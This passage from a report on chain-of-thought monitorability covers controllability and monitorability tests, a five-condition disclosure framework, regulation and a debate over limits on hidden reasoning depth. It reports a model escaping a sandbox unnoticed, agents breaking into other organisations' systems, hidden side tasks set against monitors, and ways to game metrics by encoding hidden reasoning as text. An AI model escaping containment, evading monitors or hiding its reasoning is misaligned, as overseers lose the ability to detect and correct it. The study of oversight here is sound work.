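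**Controllability tests** can show how much less control models have over their reasoning than over their answers, but they would miss a model that leaves things out of its reasoning without being told to. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed restrictions, such as avoiding the word "chromosome", 2.7 per cent of the time in its reasoning and 61.9 per cent of the time in its final answers. OpenAI has tracked this measure since GPT-5.4.

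**Monitorability tests** are the most direct, but they cover only misconduct that the testers thought of. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes giving agents a main task that would take a person between two minutes and four hours. In some runs the agent also has a hidden side task. The monitor scores every run for suspicion, and METR sets the alarm threshold so that 5 per cent of innocent runs trigger it. Using the same false-alarm rate makes monitors comparable, but a company with millions of runs a day could not investigate 5 per cent of them.

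Outside researchers can repeat some of this work because Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability tests in April 2026. These include the three kinds of test defined in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which measure whether a model's reasoning reveals the effect of a change to the prompt, the steps the model took, or a property of the result such as cheating. Publishing the tests makes them easier to check, but it also makes it easier to train models to pass them.

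Some tests give the monitor only the agent's actions, which shows what oversight would remain without readable text. In a simulated sandbox with weak protection, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 adds that the 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused, so unnoticed escapes made up at most about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex actions. Such a test would not detect a loss of readable reasoning, because the monitor never sees the reasoning.

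A good score is also only useful if somebody is running the monitor. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity in the Hugging Face incident, but the monitor was not running at the time.

### The five-condition disclosure framework

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, combine several of these measures into a list for developers to report. They describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each of which depends on the ones before it. They scored 21 candidate measures on how informative each was, how easily developers could report it and how easily outsiders could verify it, then picked at least one for each condition. In the November 2026 version, they also check what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October, and give all three the same marks.

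| Condition | What developers would report | Current disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists and complex reasoning needs it | Access to the raw text and to relevant architecture details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read it | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | Partial |
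| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Partial |
| The text helps more than watching actions alone | Monitor performance with actions only, text only, and both | Full |

If several measures get worse together, the earliest condition that no longer holds shows where monitoring first failed. If a developer moved all reasoning into vectors, for example, the first condition would fail and the other four would no longer matter.

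Architecture details scored lower than access to the text, partly because they are commercially sensitive. Davies and Bearman included them anyway, because a looped model could keep writing a chain of thought while relying on it less and less, which would give people who read only the text a false sense of security.

Davies and Bearman argue that the full list is feasible because at least one company has reported each item. Their audit fully supports this only for the last item, which OpenAI began to report with GPT-5.4 Thinking. For architecture, the evidence is mostly statements of intent. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architecture information with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of leaks. Google DeepMind says it may give evaluators raw chains of thought when a particular safety question justifies it.

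Each company also chooses its own tests, so their results are hard to compare. Google found Gemini 4 Argon no more able to control its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for length. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this in Cheng's comparison, which makes Google's finding less reassuring. Davies and Bearman deliberately left the choice of test open to make gaming harder and let methods improve, but this also lets a company pick the comparison that suits it.

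### What European rules and legal proposals would require

In 2025, researchers asked for monitorability to be reported. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns this reporting into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. The regulator can then ask questions about the filing, but it helps outside researchers only if someone publishes it.

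Proposals for stronger duties have followed. Davies and Bearman describe one, *The case for reasoning transparency*, which would require a developer that departed from written reasoning to show that monitorability had not worsened. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under ordinary disclosure an outsider has to find the problem first. Commitments or regulation could also protect transparent architectures directly.

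*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) makes a legal case for keeping AI open to scrutiny. Written after a summer in which AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems, it argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that AI must not be made more capable in ways that weaken accountability.

An industry body might do some of the checking. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards organisation that would test advanced models before deployment. The body would also need to be able to ask about architecture, because testing finished models would not reveal hidden depth.

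### Secret designs, adjustable loops and gaming

Secrecy is the largest obstacle, but verification may not require outsiders to see the design. Redwood Research proposes that outside evaluators interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. The company would then publish the approximate range of depths across its models. This range would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Early warning is most valuable for prototypes because stopping one is much easier than withdrawing a product.

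Loop counts are harder to track because a developer can raise them after release, so a report that gives only the current setting would be accurate but miss the risk. Sheffield and colleagues would first track the greatest depth in actual use. They suggest that the greatest depth a model could easily reach while still performing well would also be informative. An evaluator with enough access could test this second depth by raising the loop count, training the model a little more, and measuring whether its silent reasoning improves.

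Any published measure gives developers a reason to improve the number rather than the property it measures. For example, a company could train a model to translate its hidden vectors into long passages of text and back after each step. Every step would then pass through ordinary words, but the words would only be a code for the vectors. The third condition in the definition of NLS depth is meant to exclude this.

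Legibility scores pose a different risk. If a low depth counted only when the reasoning looked like clean English, developers would have a reason to train the reasoning to look that way, which can make it less honest. Sheffield and colleagues left legibility out of the definition of depth partly for this reason. Publishing depth and legibility as separate scores is safer than combining them.

### Whether developers should commit to a depth limit

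*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion between AI safety researchers, sets out two positions. Supporters of a limit want laboratories to rule out certain architectures in advance. Others would let developers build what they like, provided they can still catch the model misbehaving.

The opening post in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* favours letting laboratories use a model internally only if it fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor noticing, even after testers have done their best to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use text, interpretability or anything else the laboratory relies on. If monitors could no longer rely on readable reasoning but interpretability had improved enough to replace it, development could continue. A depth limit would prevent that development and would do nothing about a shallow model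 that had learned to hide its reasoning.

The main reply is that the test takes place after the company has spent heavily on the model, when many employees want to release it. The company would then tend to interpret any ambiguous result in the model's favour, and starting the training again would be extremely expensive. The tests also cover only known kinds of sabotage, while a readable chain of thought sometimes reveals problems that nobody was looking for. A new architecture might also look no worse at first, but it could make silent reasoning improve faster from one generation to the next, so the evidence would arrive after the company had come to depend on the design.

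The opening post responds that removing a feature from the next model is easier once there is clear evidence of harm. That is probably true, but this helps only if the evidence arrives in time.

Choosing the number for a limit is also difficult. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do silently. It also cites a rough calculation that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors in one set of sabotage tests would take six to eight times as many layers. These figures suggest very different limits. Both are also based on ordinary layers, and repeated layers may add less.

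A limit works better for some designs than for others. No cutoff between two and four loops is clearly right, and a strict cap would also exclude ordinary models that had grown larger. But a model that passes vectors from token to token can be hundreds or thousands of times deeper than today's transformers, so almost any reasonable limit would exclude it. The strongest case is for committing before training not to use unbounded hidden chains, and testing the results of all other designs. The reply in the neuralese discussion suggests a similar combination, with public reporting as an alternative to a pass mark. The Frontier Model Forum asks only that developers consider monitorability scores, among many other factors, when choosing an architecture.

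### Reading the indicators for Astra

The months before GPT-6 Astra's release show how the indicators would have performed.

| Date | Indicator | What an observer could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Open research | Huginn could run with more loops than it usually had in training |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | Memory prices | The contract price of a common chip rose about 5.5-fold |
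| March 2026 | Controllability tests | No tested model followed the instructions more than 15.4 per cent of the time |
| May 2026 | Government analysis | The AI Security Institute expected the foundations of oversight to erode |
| July 2026 | Open-weight models | Loopie made two loops competitive at 20 billion parameters |
| 1 September 2026 | Press leak | Astra reportedly used recurrent depth |
| 3 September 2026 | System card | Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models |

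The hardware indicators would not have given a usable warning. Break-even values barely moved, and no public evidence links the rise in memory prices to Astra's design, which OpenAI may have settled before most of the increase.

Open research gave about 18 months' notice that looping was possible, and Loopie gave two months' notice that it could be worthwhile at a moderate scale. An attentive observer might have expected a large laboratory to try it, but could not have known which one or when. The AI Security Institute's analysis in May, which Taylor and colleagues followed up in December, was right about the direction but did not concern any particular model.

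The behavioural tests were misleading until Astra's release. Neither the March results nor the earlier trend in silent ability led anyone to expect Astra's scores. The system card, published on the day of release, included a clear warning.

NLS depth was the only indicator that could have given a specific warning before training, and OpenAI did not publish it. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, since those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. At the normal rate of growth, an increase that large would take about three to five years. Redwood Research's proposal would have required a report at the prototype stage.

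Such a report would also have helped explain the decline. An increase from 6 to 40 student minutes is about 2.7 doublings. If each doubling takes 1.3 times as many layers, a model about twice as deep could account for the whole increase. Depth is therefore a more plausible main cause than it first appears from Pachocki's modest ratio. But the 1.3 figure comes from open models that also differed in other ways, and the researchers who estimated it have little confidence in the exact value. OpenAI could make depth's role much clearer by publishing Astra's depth as a multiple of its predecessor's.
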